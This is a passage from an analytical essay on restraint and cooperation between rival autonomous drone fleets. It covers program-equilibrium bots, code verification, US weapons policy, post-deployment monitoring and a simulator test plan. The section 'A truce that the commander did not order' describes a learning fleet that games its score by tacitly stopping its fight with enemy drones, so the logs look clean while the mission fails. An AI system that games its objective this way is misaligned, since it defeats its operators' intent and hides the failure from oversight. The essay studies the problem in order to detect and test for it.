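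FairBot also spares a program that always holds fire, although it could score 5 by attacking. The same paper therefore includes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would attack a program that always attacks. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but attacks the program that always holds fire. A fleet designed this way would shoot at drones that never shoot back, which is a good reason not to give a weapon the best-scoring program in the game.

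None of this would work over the strait at present. South's code would show North how South's drones recognise targets, how long they wait and how often they leave an attack unanswered, which is what North would need to defeat them. Even if South published the code, North couldn't confirm that the drones were running it, and South could replace it by radio an hour after an inspection. Cryptography can in principle prove that a hidden program has some property, but that doesn't prove that a particular drone is running it. Such properties are also much harder to prove for control software that relies on neural networks than for a few lines of logic.

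Opening only a small part of the software would reduce the secrecy problem. For instance, both sides could publish a short program that has to approve every missile launch, while keeping their sensors and tactics secret. North would still have to trust that South had not wired the missiles to bypass it. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation and transparency, along with privacy-preserving monitoring, as research directions for commitment between AI systems.

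### A truce that the commander did not order

So far, South has wanted restraint. Suppose now that its fleet program learns from experience and earns points for hours on patrol, with a penalty for each lost drone. Chasing northern drones away from the harbour takes patrol time and sometimes leads to the loss of a drone. If the fleet stops chasing them, North's drones stop shooting at it. The logs then show full patrol hours and no losses while North photographs the harbour every day. The fleet has learned the sort of truce that trench battalions hid from headquarters, but this one involves no deception, because the designers left the harbour out of the score.

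Klare also says a swarm might stop attacking the enemy, though he thinks it much more likely to fight on in an extreme way. A more ordinary reason for concern is that the pricing programs learned to keep prices high without anyone intending it.

American policy would count the harbour truce as a failure. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines failure to include a system's inability to perform as intended, and adds that minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". It requires testers to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which should include a learned truce. The directive has a term for force used against the wrong target, "unintended engagement", but no term for wrongly sparing a target.

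Restraint ordered by a commander fits the directive well. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A weapon must also keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. The older version of the directive had a specific rule for a lost link, which this requirement now covers in general terms.

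Under the directive, weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are exempt from senior review only if an operator can stop an engagement. South's drones may still return fire after losing their link, so they would probably need the review unless the deputy secretary waived it for urgent military need.

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. In late July Just Security described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

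CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that directs a force, as well as the drone or missile. Rules about replies and forgiveness belong mostly in that software, so reviewers would then examine the program that decides whether South's fleet keeps a truce. The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or alter a military AI system without the government's approval, so a supplier could not quietly add restraint of its own.

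Detecting a learned truce depends on monitoring the weapons after they enter service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so those answers may change.

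### A test with rival programs

The directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries. These tests would show whether a weapon can beat an enemy that changes tactics, but not necessarily whether it can hold fire when the enemy is willing to do the same.

South could run its control program against a range of rivals in a simulator:

1. **Quiet encounters.** Neither side has attacked. Count how often South's program fires first, and include rivals it has never met, since the pricing programs cooperated much less with unfamiliar partners.
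2. **A planted error.** Make one drone misfire and destroy another. Measure the total losses and the time until both fleets are holding again. With r = 0.5, the average should be about two losses. If it is six, the fleets are shooting more than their rules require.
3. **A deliberate cheat.** Train an opponent to exploit South's rules, including the forgiveness and the retreat from approaching drones, and measure how much it gains.
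4. **A lost link.** Repeat the first three tests with the operators cut off partway through.
5. **The mission.** Count how many northern drones reach the harbour. A program that never fires would do perfectly in the first test and badly in this one.

If the first test produces no first strikes in 1,000 encounters, the result rules out only first-strike rates above 0.3% per encounter, with about 95% confidence (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the two fleets met 10,000 times a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 first strikes a day.

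South would need about 30,000 clean encounters to rule out more than one first strike a day with the same confidence, and about 11 million to rule out more than one a year. A simulator can run that many, but the calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble real ones. South would learn very little about an unscripted approach from 11 million replays of a few scripted ones.
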